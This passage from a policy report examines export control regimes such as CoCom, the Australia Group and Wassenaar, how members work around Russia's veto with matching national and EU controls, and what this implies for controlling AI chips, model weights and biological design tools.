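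We can't observe how Soviet technology would have developed without CoCom, and we don't know how many violations went undetected. In August 1987 the CIA told American officials it had strong but inconclusive evidence of a second leak, in which Toshiba itself had passed microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979 (CIA's *The Toshiba Case*). The 1987 panel called CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", but it was mostly judging CoCom's lists and its members' commitment to them, not measuring their effect on Soviet forces.

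### The Australia Group's lists

The Australia Group began after UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, and some of the ingredients and equipment turned out to have come from Western countries. Several governments introduced export controls, but without a common framework. Australia invited them to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985, according to *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, published by the Indian defence research institute IDSA. Fifteen countries and the European Commission attended.

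Negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention were still under way, and the treaty didn't enter into force until 1997. The suppliers therefore had common controls for about 12 years before the treaty could bind anyone, and they kept supporting the talks.

The group now has five lists, which cover the chemicals used to make chemical weapons, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The equipment lists include related software and technology. Officials agree on most changes by consensus at a technical meeting, usually without needing the plenary's approval. Between meetings, members sometimes use a silence procedure, under which a change passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

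Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, finds that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of the four export control regimes at agreeing on changes to their control lists. Russia's absence probably helps, and it also lets members criticise Russia by name. In a June 2026 statement, the group's chair called for strict controls on exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent that Russia has allegedly used in Ukraine.

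But keeping Russia out hasn't made the group act quickly. It meets at most twice a year and hasn't had a major reform in the past decade, even though its members think more alike than those of the other regimes.

### How the no-undercut rule works

Suppose Germany refuses to sell a fermenter to a foreign laboratory and notifies the other members. The laboratory then orders a similar fermenter from a French company. Under the no-undercut rule, France must consult Germany before approving the sale, but Germany can't veto it.

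The rule discourages buyers from shopping around, and it reassures a government that a competitor won't quietly take the sale it refused. However, the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) limit it in three ways:

- It covers only the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with similar specifications, going to the same recipient. A buyer might avoid it by ordering through another company.
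- It stops applying when the original refusal expires or the government withdraws it.
- It doesn't cover refusals of unlisted goods under catch-all controls.

### How the lists spread to non-members

In 2014 the group created a procedure for non-members to commit formally to its rules, but only Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro have used it. Brockmann suggests that governments see this status as second-class membership with few benefits.

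Informal copying has spread much further. The Security Council's 2004 resolution also required export controls, so many governments needed lists of items to control, and the Australia Group had already published some. Most countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of these lists. Some adapt them directly, while others adopt the EU's dual-use list, which contains them.

A country that copies the lists gets no vote on them, so the rules can spread without giving more countries a veto. But the country can stop following them, and the group doesn't check compliance even among its formal adherents.

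### Is the group unfair to developing countries?

When the Chemical Weapons Convention was new, non-aligned states argued that its Article XI, which protects peaceful trade, left no room for further barriers to trade in chemicals. A country that had renounced chemical weapons and accepted inspections could still need a licence from a self-selected group of suppliers. Critics also saw the group as redundant because the convention already has its own lists of controlled chemicals. IDSA (2008) wrote that the group was known early on as an informal, rather secretive Western club, but India joined the group in 2018.

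Members reply that the convention also forbids its parties from helping anyone acquire chemical weapons, so governments have to check what their companies export. Under their guidelines, the controls are not meant to impede trade that could not contribute to such weapons. Members also argue that trustworthy controls make suppliers more willing to sell sensitive goods.

The charge of duplication is fairly weak, because the convention's lists cover chemicals but not manufacturing equipment, and the separate Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance. The charge of discrimination is harder to dismiss. Members write rules that affect other countries' trade and discuss them in private. They also keep their refusals confidential, so outsiders can't check how often legitimate buyers are refused.

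China has put its complaints into UN resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology, which the General Assembly passed in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Kazakhstan voted for all three while it was the Australia Group's only formal adherent, so a country can follow the export control lists and still object to how supplier countries run the regimes.

### Did the Australia Group prevent any weapons?

The visible evidence is mostly of failures. Syria used chemical weapons during its civil war, and in May 2026 international inspectors reported a significant find of munitions and chemicals that the former Syrian government had never declared. Export controls also do little against a country like Russia, which has its own large chemical industry.

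Successes are much harder to see than failures. A government may abandon a weapons programme because it can't buy equipment, fears discovery or no longer wants the weapon, and it rarely explains which. Confidential export refusals make successes even harder to identify. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention were overseeing the destruction of stockpiles during the same period, so nobody can isolate the Australia Group's contribution.

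### Why one regime spread further

| | CoCom | Australia Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Preserve a military and technological lead | Prevent chemical and biological weapons |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | Any buyer that might misuse the goods |
| Membership | 17 American allies, including the US | 42 countries and the EU |
| Control over a member's sales | Unanimous approval for embargoed goods | Consultation if another member has refused |
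| Sanctions | National penalties; an American threat to cut aid | National penalties only |
| Spread | Neutral countries controlled re-exports but mostly not their own goods | Many non-members copy the lists |

The regimes' different targets probably explain much of why the Australia Group's controls spread further than CoCom's. A neutral country that applied CoCom's embargo would have been taking sides in the Cold War, but a country can adopt the Australia Group's lists to stop terrorists or meet its UN obligations. SIPRI warns that wider use of controls against particular countries could damage the legitimacy of all the regimes.

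### What would transfer to AI?

CoCom is the closer model for advanced chips and chipmaking tools because these are physical goods that come from a few suppliers and that governments can define by measurable performance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium for these reasons. But CoCom's reviews would be far too slow for chips. Its members argued for ten years over which computers to deny the Soviet Union. The 1987 panel's idea that some list entries should expire unless members renew them would suit chips better.

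The Toshiba case is a warning about enforcement, because the company got a machine two storeys high past its government with a false description. Smugglers can do the same with chips that fit in a suitcase. The no-undercut rule could help stop a buyer from trying one chip supplier after another, but members would need to apply it to the company that ultimately controls the buyer.

CoCom's political conditions would be much harder to reproduce. The United States no longer has the leverage that postwar aid gave it. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking tools, backed by a threat to extend American export rules to allies' companies, but the Dutch government has objected to that threat. China is also a more capable target than the Soviet Union was. It has a hold on critical minerals, exports technology worldwide, and recruits foreign engineers.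 Levin and colleagues think it is also better at absorbing imported technology, though some similar problems still hamper it.

Neither regime offers much help with AI models that a developer has published. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up the attempt (*Sovereign by necessity* (2026)). Controls on unpublished models are more promising. The Australia Group's guidelines already cover "intangible transfers" of software and technology, and a similar rule could require developers to get a licence before sending a model's weights abroad. Companies that sell access could also tell each other about customers they have refused, although this would require sharing sensitive commercial information.

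The Australia Group is best suited to biological design tools, which are AI systems that help design proteins or DNA sequences, because it already deals with the weapons these tools could help make. Its members discussed AI in June 2026. They could control tools that nobody has published yet.

The physical steps that follow are easier to control, because a design has to be made into DNA before it can harm anyone. Rules the White House adopted on 5 November 2026 require recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The Australia Group could turn such checks into a common standard for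 other countries to copy.

A treaty ban on biological weapons would support that standard. No comparable ban covers general-purpose AI, so a country outside the group would have less reason to copy a list of restricted models, especially if the list seemed designed to preserve the group's lead.

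## Can existing regimes be repaired or widened?

Supporters of blocked export controls have tried or proposed four repairs: removing the member that blocks decisions, changing the decision rule, admitting China, or using the regime only for technical talks and making decisions elsewhere. At Wassenaar, Russia can veto all of these except the last, which members already do.

### Removing Russia

Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling or suspending a member, as a US Commerce official acknowledged in Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering 'what comes next' for multilateral export control regimes*. Members could create a procedure or expel Russia without one, but all 42 members, including Russia, would have to agree.

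In January 2024, American and EU officials were still discussing a "Wassenaar minus one", meaning either expelling Russia or carrying on without it. They reached no conclusion. CSIS warns that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members and end as "minus several". India, South Africa and Türkiye, for example, have not joined the Western sanctions on Russia.

Two other consensus bodies have suspended a member. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now called the OSCE, suspended Yugoslavia in 1992, when only Serbia and Montenegro remained in it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, suspended Russia in 2023. Both bodies limited the member's role before suspending it.

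| | Yugoslavia in the CSCE | Russia in FATF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial exclusion | May 1992: no say in decisions on the Yugoslav crisis | June 2022: no say on standards, peer reviews, governance or membership |
| Full suspension | July 1992 | February 2023 |
| Remaining duties | Pay its dues and keep its commitments | Pay its dues and apply FATF's standards |
| Remaining rights | Receive documents and circulate its own | Take part in FATF's Eurasian regional body |
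| Outcome | Rejoined in November 2000 | Still suspended in October 2025 |

The CSCE already had an exception to its consensus rule, which diplomats call "consensus minus one". In January 1992 its members, including Yugoslavia, agreed that they could act against a state without its agreement if it had committed "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its promises to the others. The CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) allows only declarations and other political steps outside that state's territory.

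Less than four months later, the other members used the rule against Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. In a statement attached to Djoric's *Letter dated 13 May 1992* to the UN Secretary-General, Yugoslavia's government complained that it "could neither accept" the decision "nor prevent its adoption".

The rule removes only one veto, so any other member could still have blocked Yugoslavia's suspension. Russia was the most likely to do so. *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 1998) describes Russia as a traditional ally of Yugoslavia that later favoured its return, but Russia let the suspension pass.

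Yugoslavia is the only state the OSCE has suspended without its consent, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*. Russia has more dependable allies than Yugoslavia had. When Ukraine called for Russia's suspension in June 2022, experts expected Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan and other allies to object, according to the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein's *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE* (2022). A single ally's objection would be enough to block the suspension, as Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* points out.

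FATF also decides by consensus but seems to apply the rule more loosely. In practice, three or four of its 39 members must object to block a proposal. In February 2018, only Turkey opposed putting Pakistan on FATF's list of countries under closer monitoring, according to Sharma, a journalist at The Tribune. Pakistan went on the list that June.

FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) also lets the plenary decide who is a member and how to run its affairs. By the time FATF suspended Russia, it had excluded the country from membership decisions for eight months. FATF did not explain in its June 2022 statement how members adopted those earlier restrictions without Russia blocking them, but the looser form of consensus is the most likely explanation.

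FATF's members were less united about going further, and decided not to put Russia on the blacklist of high-risk countries. Blacklisting it could have disrupted their own banks' dealings with Russia. Ukraine's government said it understood that consensus was difficult, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*.

Suspension can also make it harder to influence the suspended state. Perry reports that the OSCE wanted Yugoslavia to readmit its monitoring missions, including the one in Kosovo, before it would lift the suspension. Yugoslavia wanted the suspension lifted first, and the two sides were still arguing in 1998. Losing influence over Russia would matter less for AI hardware, because the aim would be to let the other members decide, not to change Russia's behaviour. But Wassenaar also covers conventional arms, and losing Russia's cooperation there would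 matter more because it is a major arms exporter.

### Changing the decision rule

Members could instead keep Russia in the regime and weaken its veto, but a new voting rule at Wassenaar would itself require consensus. The OSCE had a similar problem in 2022, when Dmytro Kuleba, then Ukraine's foreign minister, asked it to create a procedure for removing a state. Diplomats in Vienna replied that this would also require consensus.

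Even after war had broken out on its territory, Yugoslavia accepted a rule that other states soon used against it. But the country was falling apart and had few allies left. Russia is in a much stronger position, and it would know that a new rule was aimed at it.

Consensus minus one might work better at Wassenaar than at the OSCE, if members could ever adopt it. The allies expected to protect Russia at the OSCE (Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan) are not Wassenaar members. Russia would need help from a state such as India or Türkiye, which might not want to use its political capital to block a chip entry.

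The wording would have to differ from the CSCE's, though. The CSCE rule applies to states that violate their commitments, and a Wassenaar member that objects to a new list entry violates nothing, because consensus entitles it to object. Members would need a rule that let them change the list despite one or two objections, whatever the reasons for them. Every government would then lose its own veto, so even some that are annoyed with Russia might refuse.

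Smaller procedural choices can limit the damage from vetoes. Brockmann notes that Wassenaar's chair issues the statement after each plenary, so the statement doesn't need consensus. In 2022 the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both failed to agree on a public statement, while Wassenaar published one as usual. Wassenaar's regular statements since then are therefore weak evidence that Russia has refrained from blocking decisions there.

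### Admitting China

In June 2026 SIPRI suggested that members of Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group review China's "pending applications" to join. Since 2023 China has extended its national export controls far beyond the regimes' lists, especially to critical minerals and the technology for processing them. It has used these controls against the United States in trade disputes and against Japan over remarks about Taiwan.

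SIPRI argues that even small steps towards including China might encourage it to drop controls that go beyond the common standards. In the long term, China might also bring its own controls closer to the regimes' lists. China has shown some sign of interest, highlighting its work in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the other regimes in a white paper in late 2025. SIPRI concedes that admission would be "highly challenging" at present and that China may not give up a source of power it has only recently discovered.

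China's growing output is another reason to want it in the Wassenaar Arrangement. When members assess an item, they consider whether buyers can get it from non-members, according to the South China Morning Post's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). The more China makes, the harder it becomes to justify a control that doesn't cover Chinese exports. This argument for including China is fairly good for drones, which China exports in large numbers and most governments want to keep from terrorists, but poor for advanced AI chips, because China is the main buyer the United States wants to refuse.

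Admitting China would give a second rival a veto. China could block any new control on chips or chipmaking tools, and the other members could not expel it. It has already kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for ten years. Members would accept a permanent veto in return for better behaviour that China could reverse at any time.

Chinese membership would also change what governments tell each other. According to the WTO chapter *Wassenaar Arrangement*, written by the Arrangement's secretariat, members report some arms and sensitive dual-use exports, and some refused licences, but only for destinations outside the Arrangement. If China joined, these reports would no longer cover exports to China. Chinese officials could also sit in on discussions of suspicious buyers, some of them presumably Chinese.

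When deciding whether to admit a state, Wassenaar members consider whether it exports relevant goods, uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference, follows non-proliferation agreements and has fully effective controls. China already takes some of its drone controls from the Wassenaar list. But all members must agree to admit a state, and they have disagreed about China for decades. In 2000 William Reinsch, then a senior US Commerce official and later a co-author of the CSIS analysis, told the Senate that some members saw China as a market rather than a threat and wanted it to join.

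India could also block China from joining, because India belongs to all three regimes that China is outside. China, in turn, can veto India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The two could in theory agree to admit each other, but the United States and Japan would still have to accept China.

It is also unclear whether China ever applied to Wassenaar. SIPRI says China applied to all three regimes in the 2000s, but a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied for membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement". Neither account cites an application or any other primary document.

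The diplomat's version seems more likely. The newspaper also cites a 2015 report by Saferworld, a peace-building charity. The report called the prospects of China applying to Wassenaar "slim" until the Missile Technology Control Regime admitted it. In both accounts, China applied to the missile regime, in 2004 according to the newspaper. A review could therefore start with that regime, although this would do little about chips.

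If China has never applied to Wassenaar, its government would first have to ask to join a group that many in China consider hostile and humiliating. Members couldn't offer it a trial period as an observer, because Wassenaar has no observer status. They could more easily revive their formal dialogue with China, which had five rounds, the last in 2008. These talks would let the two sides compare control lists without giving China a veto.

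### Keeping the regime for technical work

Members can also leave the rules alone, work out technical definitions at Wassenaar and adopt the controls elsewhere. This needs no new procedure.

The European Commission bases its policy on this approach, and SIPRI treats the talks as a reason to preserve the regimes. CSIS reports that some Swedish industry associations disagree and want the EU to set up a regime separate from Wassenaar.

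Technical work in the export control regimes continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Brockmann reports that members submitted 105 proposals for that year's review of the Wassenaar lists. Russia chaired the Missile Technology Control Regime at the time of the invasion, and most members stopped cooperating with the chair, but their experts kept exchanging information. At the end of 2022, Wassenaar members were still discussing proposals on quantum technologies and additive manufacturing, which Brockmann expected to need more time whatever Russia did.

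This approach has a security problem, because Russian officials can attend the Wassenaar meetings. They may learn which machines and thresholds worry other governments long before any control takes effect, which gives buyers time to stock up. Governments might reasonably save their most sensitive proposals for a smaller group, but that would make the Wassenaar talks less useful.

Russia could also obstruct the talks themselves, presumably by holding up the appointment of working-group chairs or the secretariat's budget. It blocked the OSCE's budget in 2022, which left the organisation with monthly payments of one-twelfth of the previous year's budget and unable to start new projects. It doesn't seem to have done the same at Wassenaar, perhaps because it values its seat there.

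### Could the lists cover AI?

Even without vetoes, members would find some parts of AI hard to put on a control list. Hardware is the easiest to add because the Wassenaar dual-use list, which has more than 1,000 items, already has whole categories for electronics and computers. Members mainly need a better way to measure AI chips. The United States adopted one in 2023 that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was a score of 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

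AI models are harder to cover, but members could in principle add model weights to the lists, which already include software and technology and apply to electronic transfers. The United States tried this alone in January 2025, announcing a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind it.

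A threshold based on training computation doesn't measure what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below a threshold that members set only a year or two earlier. Members could test models for dangerous abilities instead, but that is harder than checking a figure on a chip's data sheet.

Published models leave a bigger gap, because Wassenaar's controls don't apply to software in the public domain. Exporters in member states would need licences for their models while competitors elsewhere gave away similar ones.

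Wassenaar's controls on hacking tools show how easily a software entry can restrict work it wasn't meant to cover. In 2013 members agreed to control systems for creating and operating "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered their ordinary work, such as reporting a flaw to a company abroad, and members added exemptions in 2017. AI researchers regularly share code and models across borders, so an entry on models would probably need similar exemptions.

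Cloud access is the hardest thing to fit into an export control regime, because the customer uses a chip without receiving it. A company in one country can rent chips in another, send its data there and get back a trained model. Members could partly address this by attaching conditions to chip exports, such as limits on which companies an overseas data centre may rent the chips to.

That method can't cover chips already in the supplier's own country. A data centre in Texas can rent computing power to a foreign company without exporting a chip, so there is no shipment to license. To close this gap, governments would have to regulate the service itself and make cloud companies check who their customers are. Wassenaar could recommend such checks in a best-practice guide (it had 25 by 2022), but members would have to adopt the guide by consensus too.

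## How do matching national controls get round a veto?

Several governments can adopt the same export control under their own laws without a regime's approval, so a rival has no joint decision to block. By the end of 2025, at least 33 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members controlled quantum computers this way. But the national lists don't fully match, and governments can apply the same list very differently. The United States alone also decides which partners get easier access to its goods.

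### The method in three steps

1. Officials agree informally on which items to control and at what technical thresholds. They can do this in Wassenaar's expert meetings or by talking to each other directly.
2. Each government adds the items to its own control list, on its own timetable. Its exporters then need a licence.
3. Each government eases licensing for partners that have adopted an equivalent control.

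The third step matters because a new control usually applies to every destination. Without relief, an American company would need a licence to send a machine to a British laboratory, even if Britain would stop the machine from going on to China. Relief also gives other governments a reason to join, since their companies can then buy American goods with less paperwork.

### The American rule of September 2024

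The clearest example is *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, a rule issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security on 6 September 2024. It added 18 entries to the US control list and revised nine others. The entries cover quantum computers and their components, 3D printers for metal parts, coatings for jet engine parts, and several items used to make advanced chips.

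The chipmaking items matter most for AI. They include dry-etching machines, which remove very thin layers of material from a silicon wafer, and the masks that carry the circuit pattern in the most advanced lithography. The rule also covers the technology for making "gate-all-around" transistors, a newer design that makes chips faster and more efficient. The rule doesn't apply this method to AI chips themselves, which the United States controls under a separate entry.

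The entry for quantum computers shows how precise the shared text has to be. It combines the number of working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with the error rate of an operation on two of them. The controls start at 34 qubits. A machine with more qubits can have a higher error rate and still need a licence, up to about 1% at 2,000 qubits. Governments working separately would have been very unlikely to all choose 34, so matching controls depend heavily on the informal drafting in the first step.

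The rule requires a licence for every destination but exempts exports to countries with equivalent controls under License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). Eight partners qualified on the first day: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. By 2 December 2024, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Slovenia had brought the total to 14, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

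A partner qualifies only for the items it controls itself:

| Item | Eligible partners, December 2024 | Which ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum computers | 14 | All |
| Dry-etching machines | 14 | All |
| Gate-all-around transistor technology | 13 | All but New Zealand |
| Cooling systems for quantum computers | 6 | Britain, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway |
| Masks for the most advanced lithography | 5 | Britain, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway |
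| Metal 3D printers | 5 | Britain, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway |

The United States deliberately made some exceptions to its controls. It normally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. For quantum technology, the Bureau waived the licence requirement for these transfers, even for citizens of restricted countries, as long as employers report on them every year. It explained that more than half of American degrees in the field go to temporary residents, so a strict rule would have been "devastating" to progress.

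American law also requires the government to seek to have these items added to an international regime's control list, so the national controls are officially a stopgap until Wassenaar adopts them.

### One machine, four destinations

Suppose an American company has orders for the same dry-etching machine from four countries.

Japan qualifies for this item, so the company can ship the machine there without applying for a licence. The exception also covers a later resale to another qualifying country, such as the Netherlands. It doesn't cover a resale to China, which would need both American and Japanese permission.

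South Korea is a US ally and a Wassenaar member, but it was not on the December 2024 list. The company would have to apply for a licence, and officials would start from a presumption of approval. They do the same for nearly all Wassenaar members, though not for Russia, as Barker explains in *Commerce implements export controls on semiconductor, additive manufacturing and quantum computing items*. South Korean buyers therefore face some delay and uncertainty because their country is outside the arrangement, but they can probably still get the machine.

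Singapore is outside Wassenaar, so officials would judge the sale case by case, asking whether the machine might add to a restricted country's military strength or destabilise the region. An order from China, a restricted country, would face a presumption of denial.

Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the item. The etching machine could go to a German buyer without a licence, but a metal 3D printer would need one because the Bureau had not recognised an equivalent German control on printers.

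None of this governs a similar machine made in Japan from Japanese parts. Only Japanese law can reliably stop that machine from reaching China. In exchange for Japan's controls, the United States drops some paperwork on sales to Japan, and a Japanese competitor becomes less likely to make a sale that an American company has lost.

### Who acted when in 2024

CSIS lists the national measures in order. The last column shows when each country first qualified for the American exception.

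| Date in 2024 | Country | What it controlled | First qualified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced chips | 6 September |
| 11 March | Britain | Quantum computing, chips, 3D printing | 6 September |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced chips | 6 September |
| 1 July | Italy | Chips, quantum technologies | 6 September |
| 1 August | Spain | Dual-use technologies | 6 September |
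| 14 August | Australia | Updated its control list | 6 September |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking, 3D printing | n/a |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment | 2 December |
| 8 September | Japan | Chips, quantum computing, electron microscopes | 6 September (etching machines), 17 September (quantum computers) |
| 15 September | Finland | New export control law takes effect | 17 September |
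| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" | 1 November |

The list is incomplete, since Germany, Denmark, New Zealand and Slovenia also qualified.

France acted seven months before the United States, so for a while its companies needed licences that many of their competitors did not. A government that goes first takes that risk without any promise that others will follow. Wassenaar members instead adopt a new entry together, but any one of them can block it.

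Ten months passed between the French controls and the last additions to the American list, whereas a new Wassenaar entry can take three years. But governments already had drafts to work from, because Wassenaar members had been discussing quantum computers and 3D printing since at least 2022. National controls on a technology that nobody has yet tried to define, such as a new kind of AI chip, would probably take longer.

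### Can allies legally control more than the regimes list?

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein reported in *COCOM's daughter?* (2022) that allies had long told Washington that their laws let them control little beyond the regimes' lists. But the Netherlands and Japan, two of the most important makers of chipmaking tools, have both since imposed controls that go beyond those lists.

The Dutch government's power comes from Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state, for reasons such as public security, control items that are not on the EU list. The American table suggests that the Dutch have used this power widely. The Netherlands qualified for no items in September 2024 but for every item on 2 December, so a broader set of Dutch controls had presumably just taken effect.

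Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets its government require licences for exports that could threaten international peace and security. In July 2023 Japan used the Act to control 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment without a Wassenaar decision. Those controls probably explain why Japan qualified for etching machines on the first day but had to wait for quantum computers.

Both governments can therefore add an item to a national list without a regime's approval. Wolf and Weinstein also wrote that, apart from the new controls on Russia and Belarus, most allies lacked the authority to aim controls at a particular country or company, and this may still be true. A Dutch official can list etching machines for every destination and then refuse applications to export them to China, but would find it harder to stop an ordinary, unlisted pump from going to a particular Chinese chip factory.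 Japan's trade ministry seems to have seen a similar gap, since in April 2024 it proposed stronger catch-all controls for goods that could help make conventional weapons.

### The EU list of September 2025

The EU turned many of these national measures into a common control. On 8 September 2025 the European Commission adopted a new version of the EU list that included items Russia had blocked. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, but neither did, and the list took effect on 15 November.

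For chips, the additions included equipment for lithography, etching and depositing layers a few atoms thick, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. They also included some advanced computing chips, such as those that customers can reprogram after manufacture. The Commission put the blocked items in a separate "500 series", so a quantum computer is item 4A506 in the EU, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains. In the United States it is 4A906.

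The legal argument depends on Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation, which lets the European Commission update the list to match commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission went beyond the obvious reading, that the regime must adopt a commitment first, and included commitments that governments had made as Wassenaar members but that "have not yet been added" to Wassenaar's list. All member states made those commitments in a declaration in May 2025.

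This reading is defensible because the article doesn't say that every other member of the regime must also accept the commitment. But it stretches the text, and an exporter who lost a large sale might challenge it in court. The Commission's 2024 White Paper had already named Article 17(1) as a possible route for blocked items, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*.

If the Commission needs all 27 EU governments to accept the commitments every time, it avoids Russia's veto, but any one of those governments can still block them.

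So far the route has worked twice. The Commission announced another update in September 2026, again with extra commitments from member states, and published it on 19 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. The Commission's five-year power to amend the list had been due to expire on 9 September 2026, but in July it asked the Parliament and the Council to let the power continue, and they apparently did.

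With the 2025 list, all 26 EU countries that belong to Wassenaar control quantum computers. So do the United States and six of its partners outside the EU, which makes 33 members. Britain also planned to adopt controls similar to the 500 series, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

### Similar lists are not identical lists

Hogan Lovells notes that before the EU update, several EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, had national lists that could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. The American table gives some idea of the effect. In December 2024, Spain qualified for quantum computers but not for their software. Italy qualified for both chips and signal amplifiers that work at the extremely low temperatures many quantum computers need, while France, Japan and Australia qualified only for the chips.

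A buyer who couldn't get an amplifier from an Italian company might therefore have tried a French one. The EU list closed that gap by including the amplifiers, but Japan and Australia are outside the EU and their controls may still differ.

Small companies find such differences especially hard to manage, as the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU has complained. A manufacturer with factories in three countries may have to check the same product against three texts.

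### Gaps inside the EU market

National controls are easy to evade inside the EU because goods move freely between its members. More than half of member states nonetheless add their own controls to the common list, according to a European Parliament briefing described by WorldECR.

Article 10 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation offers a partial remedy. It lets a government require a licence for an item because another member state has put it on a national list. The Commission publishes these lists together so that other governments can use them, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Governments can therefore match each other's controls using a ready-made text and without a joint decision, but they don't have to.

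Adding an item to the common EU list works better because the control then applies in all 27 countries at once. The gap remains for items that only some governments list, which will probably include new technologies at first.

### Who keeps track of refusals?

The American exception depends on whether a partner's control has equivalent technical parameters, not on how the partner decides licence applications. A government could add etching machines to its control list, qualify for the exception and still approve most sales to China.

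The Australia Group's no-undercut rule deals with part of this problem, and EU countries have a similar duty to consult. No published rule extends that duty to all the countries with matching controls. Wassenaar members report some refusals, but only for items on the Wassenaar list, which does not include the blocked items.

Suppose the Netherlands refuses to sell a machine to a company in Malaysia because it suspects the company of reselling to China. Japan might then approve a similar sale without knowing about the refusal. Officials may well warn each other privately, but this depends on personal contacts and goodwill.

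### How much say do partners have?

The Bureau says its 2024 rule came from "extensive discussions with international partners", and several partners had adopted their controls first, so the United States did not simply dictate the text. But it decides whether a partner's control is equivalent, and it can change the list of eligible countries on its website without the partners' agreement. It can also raise its own standard, and partners would then have to follow or lose the exception.

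If partners don't follow, CSIS expects that the United States may go back to applying its own rules to foreign companies. The Netherlands has already faced American pressure over chipmaking tools. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* gives sparing member states from facing such pressure alone as one aim of the EU list. A common list may help the Netherlands resist demands it dislikes, but it could also slow later changes because more governments would have to agree to them.

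### The case for a standing regime

Wolf and Weinstein foresaw some of these problems in May 2022. They argued that the rapid cooperation against Russia had created a chance to set up a fifth export control regime of what they called "techno-democracies". They feared that without one, the informal arrangements would fragment or lose momentum once the urgency faded.

The regime would adopt ordinary controls that Russia was blocking and deal with matters outside the existing regimes' mandates. These matters include China's use of civilian technology for its armed forces, its attempts to dominate important industries, and the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights. Wassenaar is poorly suited to them because its members agreed in its founding document not to direct it against any state or group of states.

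Wolf and Weinstein thought trying to do all this at once would fail. They proposed starting with a joint document recording the controls allies had already imposed on Russia, followed by a charter. Members would then align their existing controls on military users in countries under arms embargoes, including China, to show that the regime worked.

Members would have to pass laws allowing controls on particular countries and companies, hire more technical staff, and coordinate their licensing and enforcement. In return, they would face fewer restrictions on trade with each other, and most American rules on foreign companies' exports would no longer apply to them. That is a much better offer than the 2024 exception, which covers about two dozen entries and leaves those American rules in place.

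Their article did not name the founding members, and it left for further study how to tell a real security control from trade protection. European governments worry a good deal about this distinction. CSIS reports that they want controls that don't disproportionately benefit American companies, and that they fear a group openly aimed at China would threaten their trade and investment there.

Governments also have practical reasons for not having created the regime. Many countries tie their laws to the Wassenaar list, so replacing Wassenaar could disrupt their legal systems. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to keep the existing regimes, which would avoid that problem but require officials to staff a fifth one. CSIS adds that some experts already regard the system of licence exceptions as a de facto multilateral regime, and a more flexible one.

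The success of the national controls has probably also weakened the case for a new institution, because governments have put most of the blocked items on their lists without one. They still lack a common policy on whom to refuse, and agreeing on one would force European governments to take a position on China.

Wolf and Weinstein's fear about momentum looks about half right. The EU has extended its list twice since the American rule. But the United States appears not to have updated its table of eligible countries since December 2024, although every EU member now controls quantum computers and so has a fair claim to be on it.

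## Can a few key suppliers control AI hardware?

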